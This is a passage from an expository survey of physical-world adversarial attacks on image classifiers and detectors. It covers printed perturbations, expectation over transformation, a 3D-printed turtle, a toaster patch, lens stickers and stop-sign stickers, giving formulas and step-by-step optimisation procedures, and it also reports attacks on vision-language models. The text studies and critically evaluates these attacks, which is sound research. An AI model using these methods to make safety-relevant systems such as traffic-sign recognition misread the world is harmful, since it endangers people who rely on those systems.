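### From printer to phone

The researchers printed clean and adversarial versions of each image in pairs, several pairs to a sheet, on a Ricoh office printer at 600 dots per inch. They photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5x phone. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let a program find the page in the photo, correct the perspective and cut out each picture as a square of its original size. They discarded any photo in which the program could not read all the codes, typically losing 3% to 6% of the images.

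"Adversarial examples in the physical world" used photos taken in ordinary indoor light, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. The researchers deliberately let the distance, angle and lighting vary slightly, because such changes might disrupt a perturbation that depended on precise pixel values. They did not seek out extreme angles or difficult light.

Each combination of attack and budget had two sets of 102 images. For the average case, the researchers drew images at random to represent an attacker who cannot choose the picture. For the prefiltered case, they kept only images that the network classified correctly when clean and incorrectly, by both top-1 and top-5, once altered. The network also had to give its first choice a probability of at least 80%. This case represents an attacker who can test images on the network beforehand and print only those most likely to work.

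### Counting the images that a photograph repairs

To measure how many attacks the camera undid, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate. Let $C(x, y)$ be 1 if the network gives image $x$ its true label $y$ and 0 if it does not, and let $T$ stand for the transformation, in this case printing, photographing and cropping. With $k$ running over the images, the rate is

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(x^k, y^k)\,\big[1 - C(x^k_{adv}, y^k)\big]\,C(T(x^k_{adv}), y^k)}{\sum_k C(x^k, y^k)\,\big[1 - C(x^k_{adv}, y^k)\big]}$$

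The denominator is the number of successful attacks, meaning images that the network classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when altered. The numerator is how many of these the network classifies correctly again after the transformation.

In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, the network classifies 80 correctly, and an attack fools it on 50 of those 80. After the 50 adversarial images are printed and photographed, the network classifies 10 of them correctly again, so the destruction rate is 10/50, or 20%. The calculation excludes the 20 photographs that the network got wrong from the start and the 30 on which the attack failed.

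The 30 altered images that the network classifies correctly before printing do affect accuracy. If photographing the prints only corrects 10 misclassified images, accuracy rises from 30% to 40%. But a blurred or discoloured print can also make the network misclassify an image it previously got right. If that also happens to 10 of the 30, accuracy stays at 30%, even though photographing the prints has undone a fifth of the successful attacks.

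An image also counts as surviving if the photograph only changes one wrong label to another, or if the print is so poor that the network would have misclassified the clean version too. Readers therefore need the results for clean prints to interpret the destruction rate.

### The order of the attacks reverses

At ε = 16, the top-1 results were as follows.

| Attack and selection | Accuracy, clean photos | Accuracy, altered files | Accuracy, altered photos | Destruction rate |
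|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, average | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative, average | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class, average | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| FGSM, prefiltered | 81.8% | 0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative, prefiltered | 93.3% | 0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class, prefiltered | 95.8% | 0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

In the average case, the network classified only 1.0% of the images correctly when the least-likely-class attack was applied and the files were used directly. Accuracy rose to 60.0% on photographs of the same images in print. With FGSM, accuracy was 36.3% on the files and practically the same on the photographs.

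Accuracy on the FGSM images stayed level after printing and photographing, but the results for some individual images changed. A destruction rate of 12.5% among roughly fifty successful attacks means that about six misclassified images were classified correctly in the photographs. Since accuracy did not rise, about as many others must have gone from correct to incorrect.

Smaller perturbations survived less often. In the average case, FGSM's destruction rate rose from 12.5% at ε = 16 to 33.3% at ε = 8, 46.7% at ε = 4 and 61.1% at ε = 2. For the least-likely-class method, it was above 80% at all three smaller values of ε.

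The attacks look weaker when measured by top-5 accuracy, which was still 67.7% for the photographed FGSM images at ε = 16. An attacker who needed to push the correct label out of the top five would have succeeded about one time in three.

### Why the stronger attack is more fragile

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks find subtler perturbations, which depend on a precise combination of many pixel values that a camera easily disrupts. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it can't produce such finely tuned perturbations.

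A simpler explanation is that FGSM's perturbations are larger, which could help them survive being photographed. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full ε, while an iterative attack often moves values by less, like the red value that stopped at 124. Size may also matter for transfer between models. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) reports that the Euclidean size of an iterative perturbation correlates strongly with how often it transfers, and that with enough steps the iterative attack transfers better than FGSM.

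The 2016 figures give some reason to think that perturbation size is not the whole explanation. If the sign of each step in the 20-step attack were random, a typical pixel value would end up about √20, or 4.5, grey levels from where it started, more than twice the change FGSM makes at ε = 2. Yet both attacks lowered accuracy on photographs of the prints by about 11 percentage points, from 71.1% for clean images to 60.0% for least-likely-class images at ε = 16, and from 65.7% to 54.5% for FGSM images at ε = 2. The steps of a real attack are not random, and if they mostly cancelled each other, the perturbation would be smaller than this estimate. Measuring the Euclidean size of each perturbation before printing would settle the question, but the accuracy figures alone cannot.

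The two destruction rates also describe different sets of images, because each counts only the pictures on which its attack had fooled the network. FGSM fooled it on only about half the pictures, presumably the easier ones to attack. The least-likely-class attack fooled it on almost all of them, including pictures that the network recognized easily and could more readily recognize again once the perturbation was damaged. This difference exaggerates the gap between 12.5% and 72.2%, but it can't account for the whole reversal. The attacks rank in the same order by accuracy on photographs, which covers every image that the program could crop.

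### Confidence on the computer, failure on paper

Prefiltering, which means choosing only images on which the attack works with high confidence, helped FGSM but hurt the iterative attacks. With FGSM, the destruction rate, or the share of adversarial images that regained their correct label, fell from 12.5% in the average case to 5.1%. It rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. The iterative attacks also caused fewer errors on photographs of prefiltered images, so an attacker using them would have done better by printing images at random.

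Kurakin and colleagues take this as further evidence that the perturbations are fragile. An iterative attack has to fit the exact pixel values more closely to reach very high confidence in a wrong label, and less of that fit remains after printing.

The clean photographs suggest another possible cause. For the iterative attacks, accuracy on clean prints was 93% to 96% among the prefiltered images, compared with 71% to 73% among the random ones. The filter evidently selected pictures that the network recognizes easily, and their adversarial versions should also return easily to the correct label. For FGSM, clean accuracy hardly changed, from 79.8% to 81.8%. FGSM fails on many pictures, so requiring a confident success probably removed the ones that the network recognizes most easily. Both causes may contribute. Separating them would require printing the same pictures with low-confidence and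 high-confidence perturbations.

### Brightness, contrast, blur, noise and JPEG

Printing and photographing change an image in many ways at once. To find out which changes matter, Kurakin and colleagues applied simple digital transformations, one at a time, to adversarial versions of 1,000 validation images. They used the same images for every transformation, so the choice of images doesn't explain differences in the results.

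At ε = 16, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the successful FGSM and basic iterative images, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks, but none of them destroyed every adversarial image. FGSM images again survived most often and least-likely-class images least often.

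The arithmetic of the transformations makes this split plausible. Brightening a picture adds about the same amount to every pixel value, which preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels and so the pattern of the perturbation. Raising the contrast scales the picture and the perturbation together. Blur replaces each value with an average of its surroundings, so if an attack has raised one pixel by 16 and lowered the next by 16, averaging the two cancels both changes. JPEG compression saves space mainly by storing fine detail less precisely, and much of an adversarial perturbation is fine detail.

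Later measurements show that the amount of distortion explains little about whether an adversarial image survives printing and photographing. In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019) printed 30 ImageNet photographs, photographed the prints from the front and compared the results with the original files. The mean squared difference was 1,788.75, which corresponds to about 42 grey levels per value. That is more than twice the largest change FGSM makes at ε = 16, yet most FGSM images in the 2016 experiment remained adversarial after being printed and photographed. A shift in colour or brightness can greatly increase the squared difference without disturbing the perturbation's pattern.

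Compression can also damage the evidence that a classifier needs. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested JPEG compression and blur on attacked images, using detectors that try to distinguish generated images from real photographs. Light compression, at a JPEG quality of 90, made the detectors slightly more accurate under attack. Stronger compression removed this benefit because it made the detectors themselves less accurate. Slight and heavy blur had effects similar to those of light and strong compression. Compressing every image before classifying it is therefore a weak defence, at least for these detectors.

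### A washing machine on a phone screen

In the print experiment, the researchers had full access to the network they were attacking. They also tested several printed images on the TensorFlow Camera Demo, a phone app that labels whatever the phone is pointed at. They had not used the app's model to make the perturbations. The app labeled a clean print of a washing machine as a washer, but mislabeled adversarial prints of the same picture at ε = 4 and ε = 8.

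These perturbations had to transfer to another model and remain effective when captured by a camera. They also had to work without the QR codes and careful cropping, since TensorFlow's documentation describes the app as classifying camera frames in real time.

The app demonstration proves that such an attack is possible, but it used only a handful of prints in front of a live camera, and the researchers did not report how often the attack worked. The documentation says that the app runs a Google Inception model, which is related to the model used to make the images, so the result is weak evidence about networks of a different design.

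### What the print experiment controlled for

The clean prints are the most valuable part of the design because, without them, the errors could be attributed to bad printing. In the FGSM condition at ε = 16, accuracy was 85.3% on the clean files and 79.8% on photographs of their prints, so printing and photographing lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The perturbation lowered it by another 43 points. For the least-likely-class attack at the same ε, accuracy on clean and altered photographs differed by only 11 points.

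With about 100 images per condition, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for each accuracy and about 7 for the difference between two accuracies. The 43-point gap is far larger than chance would explain. The 11-point gap is not clearly different from zero if one treats the two sets of photographs as independent, though comparing them image by image might settle the question. The difference between FGSM and the basic iterative method on altered photographs, 36.4% against 49.0%, is also uncertain.

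The clean photographs show this noise directly because they contain no adversarial perturbation. Their accuracy still varied from 63.7% to 79.8% across the twelve average-case conditions, about as much as one would expect from drawing a new random sample each time.

The main gap is that Kurakin and colleagues report no prints with random noise of the same size. Random noise rarely fools a network when images are read directly from files. In a photographed print, noise of 16 grey levels could combine with blur and poor colour to cause more errors than either does alone, and the clean prints can't rule that out. The least-likely-class prints are partial evidence against it, since their perturbations had the same limit and the network still classified most of them correctly. But those perturbations were probably smaller on average than FGSM's, so these prints are not a fair substitute for prints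 with random noise.

The scoring was also lenient towards the attacker. Any wrong label counted as a success, even for the least-likely-class method, which aims for a specific label. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how often the network gave a photograph the label the attacker had chosen.

The near-frontal views limit the result further. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) measured the same destruction rate for photographs taken from different distances and found that changing the distance severely disrupted most attacks. The attacker in the 2016 experiment also controlled the whole picture, including the background, which someone altering a real object usually can't change.

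### Other printers, cameras and networks

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the procedure with an iPhone 13 Pro, a Canon colour laser printer and ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. They used only six pictures. Without an attack, the network classified five correctly, both as files and as prints. With their iterative attack, which took 12 steps from a random starting point, it misclassified every file at all four budgets from ε = 2 to ε = 16. It classified three of the six prints correctly at the three smaller budgets and two at ε = 16. With FGSM at ε = 16, it classified two files and two prints correctly.

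The level FGSM result resembles the one from 2016, and a better camera clearly did not fix the iterative attack's weakness on paper. But the test was so small that each picture counts for 17 percentage points, and the two attacks did equally well on paper at ε = 16. The experiment therefore confirms that printing undoes some perturbations, but it neither supports nor contradicts the reversal. When Xu and colleagues adjusted the iterative attack using photographs of its own prints, the network got all six images wrong at budgets as small as ε = 4, so taking many steps does not by itself make an attack weak on paper.

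Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with ballots in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*. They trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble, then printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial images of bubbles. They attacked four models with an iterative method limited to 16 of the 255 grey levels.

| Model | Accuracy, altered files | Accuracy, printed and scanned |
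|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 100% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 50.0% | 58.3% |

An attack that was fully successful on digital files did no damage on paper to the two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20. Most of the damage remained for CaiT, a transformer, and for the linear model. Half of the bubbles were blank and half were filled, so an accuracy of 50% can mean that the attack makes the model misclassify every bubble of one kind.

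All four models were tested with the same printer and scanner, so how well an attack survives depends on the network as well as the equipment. The recovery was due only partly to the paper, because before classification the scans also went through a denoising network that Kamal and colleagues had trained on printed and scanned images. The pictures were also simple greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels, with only two possible classes.

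The type of limit mattered too. An attack that limited the sum of all the changes, rather than the largest change, reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 70.8% on printed images, although it had been the weaker of the two on digital files. Kamal and colleagues conclude that researchers can't predict from files alone which attack will work best in print. The 2016 reversal had suggested the same, with different attacks and a different kind of picture.

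Part of the unpredictability comes from how printers produce shades. A laser printer cannot print a grey dot, so it imitates grey with a pattern of black dots, a technique called dithering. A difference of a few grey levels between two pixels may become one dot more or less, or disappear. Mahmood, Manicke and colleagues (2025) note in *Busting the Paper Ballot* that the 2016 experiment did not account for dithering. This does not invalidate the results, since the images went through a real printer, but it makes it harder to say how the results would change with a different printer.

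Visible adversarial patterns also weaken when printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99.34% of a pattern's pixels differed between the file and the printed sticker. When added digitally, the patterns lowered the average confidence of several object detectors (models that find and label objects in a scene) from 0.97 to 0.66. The printed stickers lowered it only to 0.90.

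Cameras also differ, because each type turns sensor readings into a picture in its own way. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks that exploit these differences to target one type of camera. A survival rate measured with a Nexus 5x therefore applies only to the combination of that phone, the printer used and Inception v3, and a new combination has to be tested with new prints.

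## A 3D-printed turtle and a toaster patch

In the summer of 2017, researchers disagreed about whether adversarial examples mattered outside the laboratory. The prints photographed in 2016 had faced the camera almost directly, but a camera in a moving car captures an object from many distances and angles. One group found that standard perturbations usually fail under those conditions. A reply published within days showed that perturbations can still work if the attacker plans for changes of view.

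### Cropping, distance and angle

The earliest evidence came from digital images. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) attacked ImageNet photographs with L-BFGS, then gave AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, only part of each altered picture, resized to the usual input size. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy was 78.4% on the clean photographs and 0.5% on the whole altered ones, but it returned to 78.0% when the researchers cropped the altered pictures to the labelled object.

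Removing the background accounts for little of this recovery. In a second test, Luo and colleagues computed the attack on the cropped object, which cut accuracy to 1.8%. Shifting the crop slightly to include some background raised accuracy to 76.8%.

They argue that training shows a network objects in many positions and sizes, so it learns to recognize them after a shift, but training doesn't prepare it for shifted perturbations in the same way. If the network is roughly linear near the image, its score for a cropped adversarial example is the score of the cropped object plus the effect of the cropped perturbation. Cropping preserves the object's score but weakens the perturbation's effect. The perturbations were also as small as the attack could make them, so a slight weakening could undo them. After cropping, an L-BFGS perturbation had to be about five times as large to succeed again.

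In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Jiajun Lu and three colleagues at the University of Illinois tested adversarial examples with real cameras. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the photographs to the sign and used three methods to attack YOLO, an object detector. For FGSM they used a budget of 51 on the 0 to 255 scale, about three times the largest budget in the 2016 prints. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances.

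| Printed signs | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

The iterative attack more than halved detection at 0.5 metres and had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. The perturbations made against YOLO were finely detailed, and a camera cannot resolve that detail from farther away. Perturbations made against a traffic-sign classifier were coarser, and FGSM worked better on it from the greater distance, where the destruction rate was 22%, compared with 70% at the shorter distance. An attack computed for one image therefore seems to work best at a particular distance, which need not be the shortest.

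The figures for 1.5 metres are less reliable than they seem because YOLO found only 28 of the 100 clean signs at that distance, and the destruction rates match fractions of those 28 (24 out of 28 is 86%). The researchers also acknowledged that the attack was inefficient because it targeted all of the detector's outputs, including the positions of its boxes, instead of just the score for stop signs.

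In a road test, the researchers fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball, but only for two frames, so a car that used the majority label from recent frames would still have recognized the sign.

These results show that the success of ordinary perturbations depends heavily on the view. They give little support to the advice in the paper's title, because every attack was designed for a single fixed image. The paper left open whether someone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions.

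### Optimising for many views at once

OpenAI published a reply, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), on 17 July. According to Quartz, the company's researchers put it together in the five days after the Illinois paper appeared. Athalye agreed that standard attacks are fragile. Enlarging an altered photograph of a cat by a factor of only 1.002 changed the network's label from "desktop computer" back to "tabby cat". But he also presented an altered cat photograph that kept its wrong label when rescaled, rotated or shifted.

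Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named the method expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker first chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations, such as all zooms from 1× to 5×. The attack then looks for the altered image $x'$ that gives the target label the highest log probability on average over those transformations:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{target} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

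Here $t(x')$ is the altered image after transformation $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over transformations. A program cannot try every possible transformation, but the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the program can estimate it by drawing a few new random transformations at each step and averaging their gradients.

Drawing new transformations matters, as an experiment on the cat image shows. Athalye and Sutskever tried to make Inception v3 label it "oil filter" at every zoom from 1× to 5×, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale. An ordinary iterative attack worked only at 1×. An attack optimised for zooms of 1×, 2×, 3×, 4× and 5× worked at those five but failed in between, because it had overfitted to them, as a classifier can overfit to its training images. EOT worked over the whole range.

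### Painting a turtle through a renderer

The final version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, by Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, extended the method to solid objects. The attacker keeps the object's shape but changes its texture, the flat picture that a graphics program wraps around it. The attacker needs the gradient with respect to the texture's pixels, so the calculation must pass back through the renderer, the program that draws the object from a given position.

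If the position and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the drawing is a weighted mixture of texture pixels plus a constant. With $x$ for the texture, the drawing is

$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

The matrix $M$ records how much each texture pixel contributes to each pixel of the rendered image, and $b$ holds the background. The attack doesn't depend on how the renderer computes them, because multiplying the gradient with respect to the image by the transpose of $M$ gives the gradient with respect to the texture. Texture pixels on the far side of the object contribute nothing, so their gradient is zero. Both $M$ and $b$ change with the position, so the renderer has to compute them for every new view.

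The researchers also replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on visible differences in colour:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{target} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, \lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2\big]$$

LAB codes colours so that the distance between two codes roughly matches how different the colours look to a person. The penalty is based on the difference between the altered and original objects in the same view, and a larger λ penalises visible changes more heavily.

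A 3D printer reproduces colours badly, and its errors varied from one print to the next. The researchers added rough versions of these errors to the random transformations without trying to measure them, along with lighting changes. The program shifted overall brightness by up to 0.15 in either direction on the 0 to 1 scale and multiplied it by 0.5 to 2. It also shifted red, green and blue separately by up to 0.15, multiplied each by 0.7 to 1.3, and added random noise.

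Suppose the attack aims to make the network classify a turtle as a rifle. In one step, the program might pick a view of the turtle from below, against a light background, with the red 10% too weak. The renderer supplies $M$ and $b$ for that view. The program uses them to render the turtle once with the current texture and once with the original, then weakens the red in both pictures. It takes the logarithm of the probability the network gives to "rifle" for the first picture and subtracts the penalty for the visible difference between the two pictures. It then back-propagates through the network, the colour error and $M$ to find the gradient of the result with respect to the texture. The program does the same for several other random views, moves the texture a small step in the direction of the average gradient and clips its values to the 0 to 1 range. It picks new views for the next step.

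### What the network saw

The researchers first tested the method in simulation against Inception v3. They randomly rescaled, rotated, shifted, and brightened or darkened 1,000 flat images, and added noise. The network gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of these views on average. For 200 simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%. The researchers then had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed and took 100 photographs of each. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%.

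This is a stricter test than the one in 2016, when any wrong label counted as a success. Even when the attack missed its target, the network usually gave a wrong label. After "rifle", the most frequent labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the network often labeled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The texture therefore seems to have supplied evidence for several related classes, which would be surprising if the attack had only exploited a quirk in one class's score.

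labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the announcement by the researchers' own group, states that the network calls the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint". The count of 82% contradicts that. The announcement also shows the objects fooling the network in front of backgrounds that suit their true class, such as a baseball mitt, so a telling background did not always restore the right answer.

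Two objects are a small sample, and the photographer walked around them rather than choosing viewpoints at random. The attack also had white-box access to the network. As a reply to the Illinois group, the turtle is better evidence about angle than about distance. The simulated camera could see it from any angle, but its distance varied only between 2.5 and 3 units, whereas the stop-sign test had tripled the distance. The cat covers a fivefold range of zoom. Athalye and Sutskever report that printed versions of it also fooled the network through a phone camera, but they give no success rate for the prints.

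The turtle also fooled a classifier, while the stop-sign test had mainly tested a detector. In December, members of the Illinois group themselves made physical objects that fooled two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although their method needed large perturbations (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

### Why more views cost more

The straight-line approximation behind FGSM shows why robustness to many views requires a larger perturbation. Let $g_{t,i}$ be the slope of the target's log probability with respect to pixel value $i$ in view $t$. If the perturbation only has to work in that view, its predicted gain is ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. If it has to serve all views, it can still only move each pixel value one way, so its average gain is

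$$\varepsilon \sum_i \big|\mathbb{E}_t[g_{t,i}]\big|$$

If brightening a pixel helps the attack in one view and hurts it equally in another, the two gradients cancel and changing that pixel gains nothing on average. For 25 views with equally strong but unrelated gradients, the average gradient is about a fifth as large as each one, so the attacker needs a perturbation about five times as large for the same average gain. Neighbouring views of a real object have related gradients, so the increase needed is smaller. If the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, no perturbation can work.

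Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) met the same obstacle with video in *Across Viewpoints and Time*. They wanted a single printed texture to mislead models that interpret or predict video while the camera moves along an uncontrolled path. They found that different scenes and camera paths gave poorly aligned gradients, so they had to design their optimisation to account for this.

Fine detail disappears when an object is far away, so a perturbation that has to work from a distance needs coarse patterns, which people notice more easily. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applied this in an attack on a robot gripper with a camera on its wrist. The attack used EOT to optimise the texture of a mustard bottle, starting with distant views to establish a coarse pattern and then moving closer to add detail. A flat printed pattern works less well against such a camera because it shrinks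 and distorts when seen from the side.

An attacker should therefore avoid simulating changes that will never appear in the camera's images. This is hard to do well. In *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) point out that many attacks simulate scaling, rotation and changes in brightness, although it is often unclear how much each contributes to robustness.

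### A patch that outweighs a banana

If a perturbation must be more visible to be robust, an attacker can stop trying to hide it. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a round sticker that makes a classifier label a picture a toaster, whatever else is in it. The patch can use any colours, and it covers part of the scene instead of slightly altering all of it.

They trained it with a variant of EOT that averages over scenes as well as views:

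$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(y_{target} \mid A(p, x, t, l))\big]$$

The operator $A$ rotates and rescales the patch $p$ according to $t$ and pastes it onto image $x$ at location $l$. At each step, the program pastes the current patch onto randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, in random places and sizes, and changes the patch's pixels to increase the probability the classifier assigns to "toaster". Since the photographs keep changing, the patch's effect cannot depend on any particular background. An attacker can make the patch once and share the file for others to print.

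Brown and colleagues trained one patch against five ImageNet networks together. To test transfer, they trained other patches against four of the networks and tested them on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random locations onto 400 test images. According to *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (2018), their results show that the patch must cover at least 10% of the pixels to succeed 90% of the time. In a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, that is a square about 95 pixels wide. An ordinary picture of a toaster, used as the control, did much worse than the patches.

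In the physical demonstration, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 was one of the five networks used to train the sticker, so this result shows that the sticker still works when photographed, but not that it works on other networks. The sticker had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The instructions for the printable version also advise keeping it within 20 degrees of upright. The paper's suggestion that an attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier or the camera angle therefore goes further than its physical evidence supports.

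Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how people label ImageNet. A photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so a network has to learn which object is the most salient. In their account, the patch works because it is more salient to the network than any real object. The weak result for the ordinary toaster fits this explanation, since a real toaster should otherwise have changed the network's classification about as often as the patch did.

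The way some networks compute their scores makes the explanation plausible. Near its output, ResNet-50 represents a picture as a 7 by 7 grid and averages the evidence over the 49 cells. Suppose a banana contributes 10 to the banana score in each of 15 cells, while a patch contributes 40 to the toaster score in each of 5. The averages are about 3.1 for banana and 4.1 for toaster, so toaster scores higher even though the patch covers a third as many cells as the banana. Averaging doesn't limit how much a single cell can contribute. But it can't be the whole cause, because the patch also fooled VGG16, which combines its regions in a different way.

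If salience is the reason, an object detector should behave differently, because it labels each object separately. Brown and colleagues expected it to report a toaster where the patch is and label the other objects as usual, but they did not test this.

Much of the patch's size comes from the requirement that it work anywhere in the picture. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, relaxed the requirements and fooled networks with much smaller patches. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* reports that one of these patches covered about 2% of the image and produced the chosen label 74.1% of the time. The framing attack always occupies the border of the picture. With a frame four pixels wide, covering less than 7% of the image, it produced the chosen label in 99.66% of cases, and the network's attention moved from the objects to the border. Neither attack had to work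 when photographed, so these figures are only a rough measure of how much random placement adds to a patch's size.

### Coloured dots on a camera lens

A sticker on the lens avoids most of the viewpoint problem, because the perturbation stays in the same place in the picture while the camera moves. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film and stuck it over a camera. A solid dot so close to the lens appears in the picture as a blurred, translucent spot. They modelled its effect on a pixel with value $x$ as

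$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\gamma$$

where γ is the colour of the dot and α its opacity, which is highest at the centre and fades towards the edge.

The lens removes all fine detail, which severely restricts such an attack. Printing a smaller dot doesn't help, because below a certain size the spot only becomes fainter. Li and colleagues therefore photographed scenes with and without real dots, 50 in all, and adjusted the model until it matched the photographs. The attack could then vary only the position of each dot and its colour, which had to be one of ten. Taking one dot at a time, the program tried every colour at every point of a 45 by 45 grid, 20,250 combinations in total, and kept the one that worked best at making the classifier mistake one class for another. It went through the dots repeatedly until the result stopped improving, then fine-tuned their positions.

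They tested stickers with six dots on ResNet-50 in five videos of 1,000 frames each, filmed while moving around a keyboard, a street sign or a coffee mug. On average, the network gave the chosen wrong label in about 53% of frames and the correct one in 27%. The chosen label appeared least often for the mug, which was classified as a candle in 427 frames, and most often for one of the street signs, which was classified as a guitar pick in 605. The 49.6% in the paper's abstract comes from a digital test with ten dots.

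Frames from one video resemble each other, so 5,000 frames provide far less evidence than 5,000 separate scenes. Li and colleagues give no frame counts for the same objects without a sticker, although unusual angles alone can cause errors. The frequency of the chosen label is therefore more convincing than the fall in accuracy, since there is no reason to expect an odd angle to make the classifier label a street sign as a guitar pick.

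### Surviving the camera and fooling other networks

Most of these attacks used white-box access to the networks they fooled. In *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2025), Wang, Chou and colleagues looked for perturbations that would survive being photographed and transfer to other networks. They argued that ordinary attacks fail at both because those attacks manipulate non-robust features, which small changes can reverse and which differ between networks. Their own attack extracts patterns of the target class that three networks still recognize after noise is added. It blends these patterns into the parts of the picture that the networks rely on most, and removes whatever the attack does not need.

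They printed 100 altered pictures, each 10 centimetres square, photographed them with an iPhone 14 and tested the photographs on the three networks used in the attack and nine others. The rates measure how often a network gave the chosen wrong label.

| Condition | Three networks used in the attack | Nine other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 99% | 56% |
| Photographs from 10 cm | 83% | 44% |
| Photographs from 20 cm | 74% | 38% |
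| Photographs at 45° | 56% | 22% |

The attack's success rate on image files fell by 43 percentage points when the network was changed, while photographing the prints from 10 centimetres lowered it by 12 to 16 points. Transfer to another network was thus the harder problem, at least at close range. Its success also depended strongly on the other network's design. Photographs fooled DenseNet-169, a close relative of one of the three attacked networks, 69% of the time, but a vision transformer only 14%.

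Wang and colleagues take the results as support for their account of robust features, and their attack beat four earlier ones in nearly every comparison. But people can also perceive the features it blends in, so some of its success may come from pictures that actually contain a little of the target class. Such pictures would be weaker evidence of a gap between human and machine vision.

The same pictures led MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about images, to name the target class in 32% to 44% of their answers. The rates rose to 50% to 65% when the question mentioned the target or related terms. These higher rates are hard to interpret because a leading question may prompt a model to name the target regardless of the picture.

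Attacks that use light have been especially sensitive to angle. In the same tests, the success rate of one based on reflected light fell from 41% at 15 degrees to 19% at 45 degrees, even on the networks it was made for. Earlier projector attacks optimised their patterns for a single camera position. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) instead optimises one pattern for several viewpoints and several classifiers together. It uses a simulator, trained on photographs of a scene taken from 18 positions under various projected patterns, to show how a new pattern would look from other viewpoints. In tests from 20 randomly chosen positions, it succeeded more often than earlier projector attacks.

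## Traffic signs with stickers, in the laboratory and on commercial systems

An attacker can rarely change the scene around a road sign but can stick something on the sign itself. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier then labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a moving car. But the classifier was a small network that the researchers had trained themselves. When another group later tried to stop four production cars from detecting signs, most of the attacks had no effect.

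### Keeping the perturbation on the sign

The method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\big[L(\theta,\; x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta),\; y^*)\big]$$

where $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants. The mask $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros that cancels every change outside the area of the stickers, so the attack can't make use of the background. The first term keeps the change within that area small, and λ sets how much this matters.

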